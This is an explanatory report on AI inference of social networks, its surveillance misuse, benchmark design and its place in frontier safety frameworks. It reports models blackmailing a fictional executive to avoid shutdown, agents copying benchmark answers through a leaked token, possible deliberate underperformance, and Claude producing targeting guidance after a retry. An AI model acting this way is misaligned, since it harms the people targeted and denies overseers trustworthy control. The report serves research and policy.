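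In a similar case from the report, a Chinese office that monitored religious groups had once needed many teams of analysts, but with an AI assistant a single office could produce thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases did not involve Anthropic's most powerful models.

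Claude's refusals gave only partial protection. In another Chinese case, Claude first refused to write a report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. After the user tried again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning. In the Iranian case, Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but often helped build the software for doing so.

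Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such surveillance is. The company sees little of what happens after a user leaves its service. It cites evidence that Mali's security services have detained and abducted opponents, but it does not report any arrests that resulted from the new platform or say how many of the inferred ties were correct. A person whom the police wrongly connect to a dissident could suffer as much as a real associate.

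### The dispute over domestic surveillance

Anthropic also supplies Claude to the US government, and in February 2026 the two sides argued publicly over how the military could use it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive wrote that the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and other national security agencies already used Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis. The company supported lawful foreign intelligence work but refused to allow mass surveillance within the United States. Common Dreams quotes Amodei calling such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values".

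The other disputed use was autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to provide full access to its models, according to TechRadar's *‘We cannot in good conscience accede to their request’*, and Amodei refused. On 4 March the company received a letter designating it a supply chain risk to national security. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei called the action legally unsound and said Anthropic would challenge it in court. He also argued that the designation covered only the use of Claude directly within the department's contracts, not contractors' other uses of it.

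This dispute was about what the department was permitted to do with Claude. It shows that Anthropic considered mass domestic surveillance a serious enough possibility to risk its government business over. It is not evidence that the department had used Claude for this, or of how accurately Claude can map ties. A surveillance programme could do a great deal of harm with a mediocre map, and most of its work might be searching and summarising records.

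### A model that finds leverage

A model might also use what it learns about relationships for its own ends. In the 2025 experiment *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, though nobody had asked them to. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers, and Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs of one version of this scenario.

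To do this, a model had to recognise that the executive had power over its future, that the affair was a secret, and that he would fear certain people finding out. Connecting these facts and putting them to use goes further than labelling two people as colleagues or spouses.

But the experiment was designed to test what models would do, and the information was easy to find. The emails made both the affair and the planned shutdown clear and contained little unrelated material. The researchers acknowledged that putting so many important details close together may have made blackmail seem an unusually obvious option. The 96% is therefore a rate of misbehaviour in one artificial situation, not a measure of how well models map relationships.

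The best agents in the simulated Slack workspace usually found the hidden patterns. Such an agent could probably also find compromising relationships in a large inbox, but that conclusion combines the Slack results with a separate test of whether models would exploit facts that were easy to find.

### Journalism, research and the workplace

Many legitimate users want the same information. Journalists, for example, trace connections between powerful people. *The New York Times* did this with the Epstein files, using a model mainly for searching, and reporters still had to check its leads.

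Investigators who work from public sources face the same problem. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies of AI in this kind of work. More than 20 named hallucination, in which a model makes up information, as a concern. Only one measured its rate in a complete system built for such investigations, reporting 4% under favourable conditions that other researchers could not reproduce.

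Even a low rate of invented ties can make a map of a network unreliable. If 4% of a system's claims about ties were invented, and the errors were independent, a report with 50 claims would contain two false ones on average and have only a 13% chance of containing none. A journalist can check 50 claims by hand, but an investigator who maps thousands of people cannot easily check every claim.

Palmieri and colleagues also found that researchers had tested AI agents for these investigations only under benign conditions. In practice, somebody under investigation could publish false information to fake or disguise a tie. They conclude that models should help gather and sort material while human analysts remain responsible for checking it and making decisions.

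Its comparison of two other tests shows that a high score on isolated questions is poor evidence that a system can carry out an investigation. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, GPT-4o got 91% right, while human experts averaged 72%. In a test based on analysts' real work, none of the models reached an acceptable standard when describing complex attackers or writing reports, though newer models may do better.

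People who study elites often want the map itself. Researchers interested in overall patterns, as in the study of Austrian and Polish politicians, can tolerate missing ties much better than a reporter who wants to know whether two particular people met.

Finding experts within a company requires less social inference. An employee looking for someone who understands a piece of software needs to know what colleagues have worked on, and may not care whom those colleagues trust. Models did poorly even at this in the study of real Slack messages, but a mistake usually does little harm because the employee can ask someone else.

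Detecting insider threats, such as employees who steal data, is much riskier. A map could help an investigator notice that someone has begun contacting people outside their usual circle, but people do that for many innocent reasons. Suppose five people in a company of 10,000 are stealing data, and a system catches four of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag about 100 innocent employees along with the four thieves. Unusual access to files would often be better evidence than a change in someone's relationships.

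Mistakes do less harm in fraud detection because a warning about an email does not accuse a colleague of anything. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI found that people used its models to detect scams three times as often as to create them. Most of these people could check for scams without a social map, by pasting a suspicious message into a chatbot and asking about it. A map would help most when the message looks normal and the only clue is that this sender would never make such a request of this recipient.

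## What a direct test would have to measure

No published benchmark appears to score current models on a full map of who reports to whom, who influences whom and who trusts whom. A related benchmark, *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), tests how well AI agents sort scattered records, such as meeting recaps and design proposals, into a hierarchy of folders. An agent could group the parts of a proposal correctly but file it under the wrong team, so the researchers measured agreement at every level. The best of 45 systems scored 83.2 out of 100. A model mapping a company could similarly sort staff into the right teams but put a team under the wrong director.

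A direct test needs traces for the models to read, an independent record of the network, and results from other methods on the same material. The independent record is the hardest of these to get. It must cover reporting lines, influence and trust separately, because a single average score could hide the fact that a model infers reporting lines well but trust badly.

### Where the answers could come from

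Historical archives contain real behaviour, and the organisation charts attached to Enron's emails can be used to check a model's inferences about rank. But models have probably trained on these emails and on accounts of who ran the company, and it is too late to ask Enron's staff whom they trusted in 2001. Flynt (2026) notes in *OrgForge* that the Avocado collection, a newer corporate archive, also contains only email.

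In a simulated organisation, the designer decides the answers. OrgForge uses an ordinary program to keep track of the facts, such as who is on call, while language models write the messages. A run of 60 simulated days produced 4,788 documents, including 3,158 Slack threads. The program also gives each relationship a strength. Two people in the same department start at 10.5, the heads of two departments at 5.5, and any other pair at 0.5. Each day, the strength changes to

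max(0.5, 0.97 × old strength + boost).

The boost is 4 if the two people handled an emergency together, 3 if they reviewed code, 2 for a one-to-one meeting, 1.5 for a Slack exchange and 0 for no contact.

If two people in the same department stop talking, their relationship loses half its strength in about 23 days, so a strong relationship in this company is largely one with recent contact. The strength is also the same in both directions, so it cannot represent someone who trusts a colleague without being trusted back. These choices suit Flynt's aim of producing consistent business documents. But if relationship strength were used as the answer key for trust, a program that counted messages would score well, and a model that detected trust between two people who rarely speak would lose marks.

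*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) used the simulator to test whether models can detect employees who harm their company. The models read 2,904 records, of which 106 came from planted misconduct, and the answers were in a separate file. In one scenario, an employee, Jax, phones a colleague, Chris, as part of a trick to get into Chris's account. Seventeen minutes later, someone logs in to the account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models connected the call to the login, but eight still treated Chris as a suspect, although he was working normally on his usual devices that day.

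Those eight models made no other false accusation in their final verdicts, so accusing Chris accounts for the whole difference between their F1 of 0.80 and the other two models' perfect score. Exact ground truth lets us find the faulty inference, but the test needs many more companies if its ranking depends on one invented employee.

Simulations with fixed rules may also be too easy. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had language models plan employees' actions and write their messages in simulated organisations of 20 people. Existing detection programs had an average F1 of 0.83 on the resulting logs, compared with 0.99 on an older dataset with rule-based behaviour. But as Flynt points out, documents can contradict one another when models also control the facts. If models chose their own friends, the answer key would also contain their assumptions about friendship, such as the exaggerated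 role of political party that Chang and colleagues found.

Invented messages can still involve real people. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) contains 65 messages written on themes from the Enron archive and 206 office tasks for AI agents, such as scheduling meetings and sorting mail. The best agent passed 33.5% of the tasks. The messages are new but keep names, email addresses and roles associated with real people, and Singh and colleagues warn against treating synthetic content as anonymised data. In a test of social inference, a model could attribute a false relationship to a real person, or answer from what it remembers about that person. Such a test would also have to remove the staff directory in EmailBench's full design, which has functions for looking up managers and their direct reports.

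The most realistic answers would come from an organisation whose staff agreed to share their messages and fill in a survey. Researchers could ask staff whom they go to for advice, whose objection would make them change a plan, and whom they would tell about a serious mistake. This takes much more work than downloading an archive. *Collecting survey-based social network information in work organizations* covers winning top management's commitment, deciding who belongs to the network, getting enough people to respond, and advising the organisation without breaking confidentiality.

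Some people will not answer the survey. *Patterns of collaboration in complex networks* reports a response rate of 76.5% for a survey that listed every member by name, job title and workplace to help people remember. If the test's answer key relies on people's own reports of whom they trust, a survey like this can't supply those reports for the other 23.5%. The scoring should leave out trust ties from those people, because otherwise a model would lose points for correctly finding one.

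Consent is also harder to get for ties than for facts about individuals, because a tie involves two people. In their study of expertise on Slack, Watanabe and Ishimaru included only 27 of the 43 users (63%), mainly because they could not reach the others. Those 27 people make up only 351 of the 903 possible pairs (39%).

A survey may also record fewer ties than the messages suggest. Wuchty and Uzzi (2011) explain in *Human Communication Dynamics in Digital Footsteps* that email captures all of a person's contacts, while people regard only some of them as significant. A model that lists every regular correspondent would therefore have low precision against a survey about advice. A fair test must ask the model the same question the staff answered.

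The best plan is probably to get the main scores from many simulated companies and check them against results from a few real organisations that consent to take part. If the models that do best in simulation do no better than the others on real staff, the simulated scores are of little use.

### Stated and unstated ties

Suppose a firm has 60 people and 59 reporting lines. For 45 of those lines, the employee's email signature names the manager. The other 14 aren't stated anywhere in writing, so a reader has to infer them from who approves each employee's leave, sets their deadlines and corrects their work.

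One model copies the 45 reporting lines from the signatures and infers no others. A second model misses five of those lines but names a manager for each of the 14 remaining employees and gets nine right.

| | Copying model | Inferring model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated lines found (of 45) | 45 | 40 |
| Unstated lines found (of 14) | 0 | 9 |
| False lines | 0 | 5 |
| Precision | 100% | 91% |
| Recall | 76% | 83% |
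| F1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Recall on unstated lines | 0% | 64% |

The two models have the same F1, but the first has inferred nothing, so stated and unstated ties need separate scores. The score for stated ties measures how well a model finds and copies information, a useful task that a search program might do equally well. Only the score for unstated ties measures whether the model can find a hidden structure.

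Researchers would have to search the whole archive to separate the two groups, because a reporting line missing from a signature may appear in a farewell message or a meeting invitation. They could also delete the signatures and rerun the test, much as Lermen and colleagues removed the public links between accounts before trying to match them.

Some ties will leave no evidence. If two colleagues confide in each other only over lunch, a model that misses the tie has not misread anything. Human readers could mark which unstated ties have some support in the messages, and the researchers could report recall for those ties and for the full network. Recall for the supported ties would measure how well the model reads the evidence, while recall for the full network would show how much of the real network an observer could recover.

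### What the model adds

The easiest comparison is with simple network statistics. In *Combining Machine Learning and Social Network Analysis to Reveal the Organizational Structures*, Nurek and Michalski (2019) inferred much of a company's structure from its communication metadata. If a language model reads every message but maps the structure no better than a count of who writes to whom, it has gained nothing from the content.

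The result of such a comparison can depend on how researchers choose the pairs. Huang and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict Academic Collaboration?*, gave an open model, Qwen2.5-72B, the profiles of pairs of AI researchers and asked whether each pair would write a paper together. In a sample of 5,000 pairs from the earliest period, only 47 did. The best network statistic had an AUC of 0.805 and the model 0.714. In a sample with equal numbers of pairs who did and did not collaborate, the best statistic had an AUC of 0.538 and the model 0.658. The second sample also drew pairs evenly across the range of Adamic/Adar scores, which probably made that statistic less useful.

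The sample of 5,000 pairs is much closer to the task of mapping a real organisation, where most pairs have no tie. The model found 43 of the 47 collaborations, but it also predicted one for between 60% and 90% of the pairs with no collaboration. Only 1.0% to 1.4% of its predicted collaborations were therefore real, compared with 0.9% of all pairs in the sample. In a pilot, adding network statistics to the model's instructions made its predictions worse, so researchers should test whether a combined method outperforms each method alone rather than assume it will.

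A comparison with people shows whether the model changes what somebody could do anyway. The people who did the SlackBench tasks could use AI tools, so their score doesn't show how well they would have done alone. An uplift trial separates these cases. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend at least three conditions:

- People work without AI but with a search engine and their other usual tools.
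- The model works alone.
- People work with the model.

The main measure is the uplift ratio,

U = score of people with the model ÷ score of people alone.

A second ratio divides the score of people with the model by the score of people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher. Suppose analysts alone find 4 of the 14 unstated reporting lines on average, the model alone finds 7, and analysts with the model find 8. The uplift ratio is 8/4, or 2, but the second ratio is 8/7, or about 1.14, so the analysts are mostly passing on what the model found.

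If people working without the model find nothing, the uplift ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has created a new ability. But with only 14 lines to find, one lucky guess by someone without the model could make the ratio finite. The recall ratio also does not count false ties. A trial should therefore also report the raw counts, precision and hours spent. Hours matter because much of a model's value to an investigator may be the labour it saves.

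Before the trial, the researchers should decide what increase would matter and recruit enough people to detect it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a 95% chance of detecting it, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. Their example is a fivefold increase, which would be impossible here because 14 is only 3.5 times 4. If individual analysts' results had a standard deviation of three lines, a 95% chance of detecting an increase of two lines would require about 59 people in each group, and the more usual 80% chance would require about 36.

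Published trials have been smaller and on other subjects. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations of models on harmful tasks, all involving biological, chemical or similar weapons, or cyberattacks. Four of them give no sample size, and one of the larger trials had 25 people per condition. A trial this small can find no significant difference even if the model helped. To show that any uplift is small, the researchers would need a separate test of whether it is below a limit they set in advance.

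Mapping a real company's staff without permission would be unethical, so participants would have to map a simulated company or one that has consented. The researchers would then need evidence that success there predicts success at other companies. Models also change faster than anyone can run large trials. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using benchmark scores to forecast the uplift from a new model, and running human trials only for spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. Nobody has the data to make such a forecast for social inference.

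### Confidence, blanks and refusals

A map is more useful if it shows which ties are doubtful. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 80% of the ties given 80% confidence are real. Researchers should check this among the ties a model claims, rather than over all possible pairs. In a firm where one pair in a hundred has a reporting line, a model that gave every pair a 1% chance would be perfectly calibrated across all pairs but would not identify anyone's manager.

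The scoring should also penalize false ties, so that leaving out a doubtful tie can be the better choice. If a correct tie adds one point, a false one subtracts three and a blank adds nothing, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average. Guessing then raises the expected score only when p is above 0.75. The right penalty depends on the use, since a journalist who will check every lead can accept more errors than a police force that may act on the leads.

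A direct test should include some questions that have no answer. Li and colleagues included 48 such tasks in their Slack benchmark and gave credit only if the agent also identified why it couldn't answer. In a quarter of them, GPT-6 Astra first gave a specific answer and later clarified that it rested on a different premise. A map of social structure would probably leave out that correction. Flynt also ran the models on records from before any misconduct began. DeepSeek v3.2 flagged one of 48 innocent employees and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39, although both had the same F1 for their final verdicts. A test of social inference could likewise include teams without a hidden leader and employees who confide in nobody.

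A refusal can be hard to recognise. GPT-5 failed 71 of the 206 tasks in EmailBench without using any tools, and Singh and colleagues note that only its replies could show whether it refused, thought it lacked the means or answered without looking anything up. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models may also deliberately underperform in a test. A model that refuses to map a company's informal leaders for an investigator may still map them for a manager planning a new employee's first week. Researchers should count refusals separately and repeat the task with a harmless purpose. A developer could also test a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse.

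### Memory and leaked answers

Researchers can test whether a model relies on memory by running it once on the original archive and once on a copy with invented names throughout, including in addresses and signatures. If it finds 80% of the ties in the original and 65% in the copy, some of the first score probably came from memory. The invented names should suggest the same sex and ethnic background as the real ones, because models may also use those clues to guess who knows whom.

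A stricter version exchanges the names of a chief executive and a junior clerk. A model that relies on the messages should put the clerk's name at the top of the chart, while one that relies on memory may leave the executive's name there. Even with names changed, a model could identify Enron as the energy company that collapsed in late 2001 after its chief executive resigned in August, and may then recall its real hierarchy. Researchers should therefore also ask for the chart without supplying any documents, to see how much of it the model can produce from memory.

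A new simulated company avoids this problem only until someone publishes its data. Flynt put the full record of events from an OrgForge run online, where future models could train on it. A test could use a new company each time, since the simulator can generate others with different staff and events.

An agent can also look for the answers during the test. While developing their benchmark, Li and colleagues gave agents an access token that happened to open the private repository containing the questions and answers, and a few agents copied the answers. The researchers have decided to share the full set only with other researchers who request it. In a test of social inference, a copied answer would look like a very perceptive one. The answers should therefore be on a separate system, and someone should read the logs of any agent that does surprisingly well.

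### Consent and publication

An employee who refuses to take part will still appear in colleagues' messages and survey answers. Visible Network Labs' *The Ethics of Social Network Analysis* (2021) points out that such people have no chance to decline, and that anonymity is almost impossible in a network survey because researchers need names to match the answers. Removing the names later may not help much, because everybody in a small firm may recognise the only person with nine direct reports.

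Employees are also less free to refuse consent. *Ethical Implications of Network Data in Business* (2020) argues that managers' legal authority over employees makes ethical problems more pervasive in this kind of research than in many other fields. An employee may be afraid to say no once the chief executive has agreed, and managers could use a map of influence to decide whom to dismiss. The researchers should ask each person privately, keep refusals and individual results from management, and remove both sides of any conversation with someone who has not agreed. This would leave gaps in the archive, and the researchers would have to report how many.

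Using a language model can also expose private messages. Watanabe and Ishimaru sent parts of the Slack messages to outside AI companies. Their participants had agreed to this, but many organisations would not allow it. Running a model on the organisation's own computers would keep the messages private. However, the strongest models are generally available only through their developers, so testing them would need a special arrangement with those companies.

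Researchers should not publish a real organisation's messages or its map of trust, even with names removed. Simulated companies are a harder case, because a public test would let outsiders check the results and compare defences, but developers of surveillance tools could also use it to choose a model and improve the instructions they give it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes host a secure register of plans for sensitive trials, with independent review before data collection starts. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the scoring method, the overall results and one simulated company, and to share the other companies and their answers only with researchers approved by an independent body.

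## Whether the capability belongs in dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. If they added social inference to these evaluations, a high score could lead them to delay a release or restrict who may use the model.

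The main developers' frameworks contain no argument for or against including social inference in dangerous-capability evaluations. The closest debate is about persuasion, which some developers treat as a dangerous capability and others do not. Any argument about social inference has to draw on that debate and on the reasons developers give for the capabilities they currently list.

### What the frameworks cover

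Anthropic published the first company policy on severe AI risks in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by December 2025. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only two companies, Google DeepMind and the chipmaker Nvidia, listed manipulation, and none listed surveillance.

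OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It relies instead on rules against political manipulation and on investigations of misuse.

A year later, OpenAI (2026) addressed manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which here includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets no capability levels for it. The company believes monitoring after release may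 work better than testing before release.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a level for manipulation, though the company calls it exploratory. A model reaches this level if, by interacting with people, it can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. A model that only mapped social structure for a human manipulator would therefore not reach it.

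Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, has no threshold for manipulation. The company reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deals with other concerns through its usage policy and research on social effects.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Developers who sign the code must consider four specified risks, one of which is manipulating large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or "personalised targeting".

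| Framework | Main risks | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Excluded |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Included, without levels |
| Anthropic | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | No threshold |
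| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Exploratory level |
| EU code | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Included |

None of these lists includes surveillance, profiling or network mapping. The EU code comes closest because it mentions personalised targeting, which may well depend on knowing whom the target trusts. Signatories must also look for risks beyond the specified four, drawing on examples that include privacy, democratic processes and the concentration of power. A developer could therefore add social inference. But the code requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is hard to show if older or smaller models can do much of the same work.

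OpenAI's documents cover some uses of social inference without naming the skill. OpenAI studies, but does not formally track, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". In OpenAI's other framework, loss of control includes autonomous acts that would count as extortion if a person committed them. The models that blackmailed a fictional executive in Anthropic's 2025 experiment would fit that description. Both descriptions concern what a model does with its knowledge of people, so a model that could map an organisation perfectly but took no harmful action would not meet either one.

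Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers a wider list of risks but also lacks a test of how well models map hidden social structure. Its seven areas are cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. The laboratory tested 18 models and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, a rating that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. In the collusion test, groups of agents used impersonation and social engineering to obtain money or sensitive information. An agent that understood who trusted whom would probably do better at this, but the test measures fraud, not the accuracy of the agent's map.

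### The case for including it

Social inference can contribute to several serious harms. A fraudster can use it to work out whom a target trusts and impersonate that person, and a security service can use it to find a dissident's friends. Developers have already caught people using models to analyse the contacts of opposition groups. One test might therefore give information about fraud, manipulation and repression.

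The best reply is that a map is only one of the things needed to do harm, and often an easy one to obtain. A state with telephone records and informants may already know who is close to whom, and it may be willing to arrest people based on a poor map. A model that infers relationships more accurately adds little for such a state. Inference matters more to someone who has only public traces and cannot force anyone to talk. The strength of this reply depends on which of these users poses the greater danger, and the documented cases of repression mostly involve states or people working for them.

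A seizure of power would be the most serious of these harms. A small group planning a coup has to know which commanders and officials matter in practice, who would refuse an illegal order, whom the others would follow, and who would warn the government. An organisation chart shows very little of this. Plotters usually have to sound people out, and everyone they approach may report them. A model that inferred loyalties from messages could let them approach fewer people.

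A good map could make a coup plot much more likely to stay secret. Suppose each person the plotters approach has a 3% chance of reporting them, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports the plot is about 22% if they approach 50 people, and about 63% if a good map lets them approach only 15. After the coup, they could use the same map to find the people around whom resistance was likely to form.

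Social inference may be of limited use to coup plotters. They would have to rely on inferences about trust and loyalty, where there is the least evidence that models are accurate, and one mistake could expose them. A government could use a similar map to detect the plot. AI might also make human loyalty less important, since plotters would need fewer soldiers and officials if machines could do their work. Social inference may therefore be most useful to plotters while AI can read an institution's messages but can't yet replace its staff. Even once AI can replace the staff, though, a new regime would want to know who might organise against it.

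The most dangerous plotters might be people inside a government or an AI company who can use a model without its normal safeguards. Developers disagree about how much protection this threat requires. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, every leading developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders could not use it to cause a catastrophe. It adds that even chief executives may need limits on their access. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now against insider misuse of the weapons, cyber and manipulation capabilities on its list. Testing a model without its safeguards would show what an insider could gain from it, which can't be learned from the public version's refusals.

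Even if models map people no better than a patient analyst would, their lower cost is a reason for concern. The researchers who labelled Reddit profiles by hand took about 13 minutes per profile, so a million profiles would take one person about 120 years of full-time work. Casoria and Romano's system could process a million people for less than $200,000. The tasks differ, and both involved facts about individuals more than ties between them, but the gap is large enough that more organizations could afford to monitor a whole city.

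Under OpenAI's criteria, a model that only makes surveillance cheaper could still belong in a dangerous-capability evaluation. OpenAI counts a harm as "net new" if nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021 at the same scale or cost, or if the actor in question could not have. An accuracy score does not capture this. Two models that both find 60% of the ties in a company would look equally dangerous, even if one cost a hundredth as much to run. A useful evaluation would have to report the cost of finding each correct tie and the number of false ones that somebody would have to check.

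The last main argument for inclusion is early warning, since developers could test each new model and see a sharp improvement before release. This warning would come late for the surveillance of activists, because people have already used models weaker than the best available for this purpose. It could still be useful for the ability to infer trust from weak evidence, which models have not clearly mastered. But developers would need to know which score should worry them, and no study has linked a score on social inference to any amount of harm.

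### The case against

Most misuse of a social map would harm one person or one company at a time. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, which give a mixed result when applied to social inference:

| Criterion | What it requires | Social inference |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path to severe harm | Yes, through repression or a coup |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Not yet |
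| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Only in extreme cases |
| Net new | Impossible with the tools of 2021 at that scale or cost, or for that actor | Possibly, because of lower costs |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Immediate harm, or harm that nobody can feasibly remedy | Usually not, though a coup may be hard to reverse |

Persuasion failed the same test, even though it can lead to mass harm more directly than social inference can. It would be odd for OpenAI to track social inference but not the manipulation it would be used for.

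The definition of severe harm is open to challenge because it suits sudden disasters better than slow ones. Suppose better maps led to 30 extra wrongful imprisonments a year in each of 40 countries. After five years there would be 6,000 victims, but no single incident would be large, and a prison sentence might not count as a grave injury. The EU code gives more weight to such cases because it treats risks to fundamental rights as a separate type of risk. This is a good reason for developers to measure harms to rights, but a weaker reason to put them in a framework built for catastrophes, where an alarm may stop a release altogether.

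Another objection is that social inference is hard to separate from reading comprehension. A model that understands why Owen confides in Lena uses the same ability to summarise a novel or answer an awkward email. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a related problem in safety research, where scores on safety benchmarks often rise as models become more capable in general. A benchmark of social inference could likewise measure general ability while being labelled a test of a dangerous capability. Developers also could not remove the skill without making the model worse at ordinary work.

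Supporters of inclusion can point out that frameworks already cover skills with many legitimate uses. For example, OpenAI tracks cyber capabilities even though security staff need to find the same software flaws that attackers do. OpenAI also states that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability, because a developer can add safeguards instead.

It is hard to find a safeguard that would work here. Anthropic protects its models against biological misuse partly with classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), and it exempts some trusted users. Requests about dangerous pathogens have a distinctive subject, but a salesman, a journalist or a fraudster could ask a model to work out who influences a finance director in almost the same words. Blocking all such requests would mostly obstruct legitimate users.

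A more promising safeguard would be to monitor patterns of use. A developer could review accounts that build profiles of thousands of private individuals, or that combine maps with questions about relatives abroad. This doesn't depend much on a capability score, because a developer could start monitoring today whether its latest model found 60% of unstated ties or 80%.

Critics can also object that nobody has measured how much models help with social mapping beyond existing tools. Developers normally define their thresholds by such a comparison, though they choose different baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for novel weapons, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. The choice of baseline would matter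 for social mapping because the tools of 2021 already included the network statistics that work fairly well on rank. A model might add little to those statistics for identifying senior staff, but a lot for working out who confides in whom.

The lack of evidence is a reason to run a trial before setting a threshold, but it doesn't show whether the uplift is large or small. Developers also had little evidence about uplift when they set thresholds for biological weapons. The few existing trials are small, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that companies' methods differed too much for useful comparison. But a biological weapon could do much more harm, so acting on little evidence is easier to justify there.

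Privacy law and usage policies may fit the problem better because, unlike a capability score, they can distinguish between users and purposes. A company may have good reasons to map the informal network of staff who have agreed to it, and a stalker has none, but the model needs the same skill for both. OpenAI follows this reasoning for persuasion by setting rules about what people may do and investigating those who break them.

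A usage policy protects people only while the user depends on the company that wrote it. Someone who runs an open model on their own computers can ignore it, as the operators of the surveillance platform in Mali did when they carried on after Anthropic's ban. The law is also a weak defence when the government does the spying. For open models, a capability evaluation could help only if the developer used the result to decide whether to release the model, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy.

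On present evidence, the objections are strong enough to rule out a threshold that would automatically hold back a model. Nobody knows what score would indicate danger, and a developer whose model reached that score would have few useful safeguards to add. There are still several ways to test the capability without giving it its own threshold.

### Adding it to tests of manipulation and cyberattacks

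Developers could measure how much social inference helps a model do something harmful. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies that this measurement could build on, with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers recorded each participant's views, then randomly assigned people to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison group without AI. Afterwards they measured everyone's views again and observed their choices, for instance in a simulated investment. The model was least effective on health, and success in one subject did not predict success in another.

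Researchers could test the manipulating model under three conditions: with a correct map of whom the participant trusts, with a map of another person's relationships, and with a map it has to infer from the participant's messages. Suppose the model changed the choices of 30%, 20% and 26% of participants, respectively. Compared with the other person's map, the correct map would then add ten percentage points and the inferred map six. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the six-point difference, the researchers would need about 770 people in each group, which is realistic for such a study.

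The same approach would work for cyberattacks. Researchers could require an agent in a simulated company to find out who approves payments before it writes a phishing email. If the agent failed, they could supply the answer and see whether the attack then succeeded. This would show whether poor social inference had held the agent back.

Such tests tie the capability to a recognisable harm and fit risk categories that developers already use, but they would miss surveillance. A police force can arrest everyone around a dissident without persuading or deceiving anybody, so a model could be extremely useful to it and still do badly on every test of manipulation. King's finding about different subjects also suggests that one or two scenarios would not be enough.

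### Reporting it without a threshold

A developer could instead publish a social inference score with each major model and attach no automatic consequence to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done something similar. OpenAI's "Research Categories" cover capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not meet its five criteria. The company develops threat models and better tests for these capabilities, and shares summaries of its findings where it can. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would get more testing, but would no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically.

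Google DeepMind's new "Tracked Capability Levels" are stricter, covering risks that are significant but less than severe. A model that reaches one of these levels still needs an assessment and proportionate safeguards. Google DeepMind has set them only for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research and misalignment, but says it may add others. A level for social inference could be added once somebody works out how much skill creates a significant risk.

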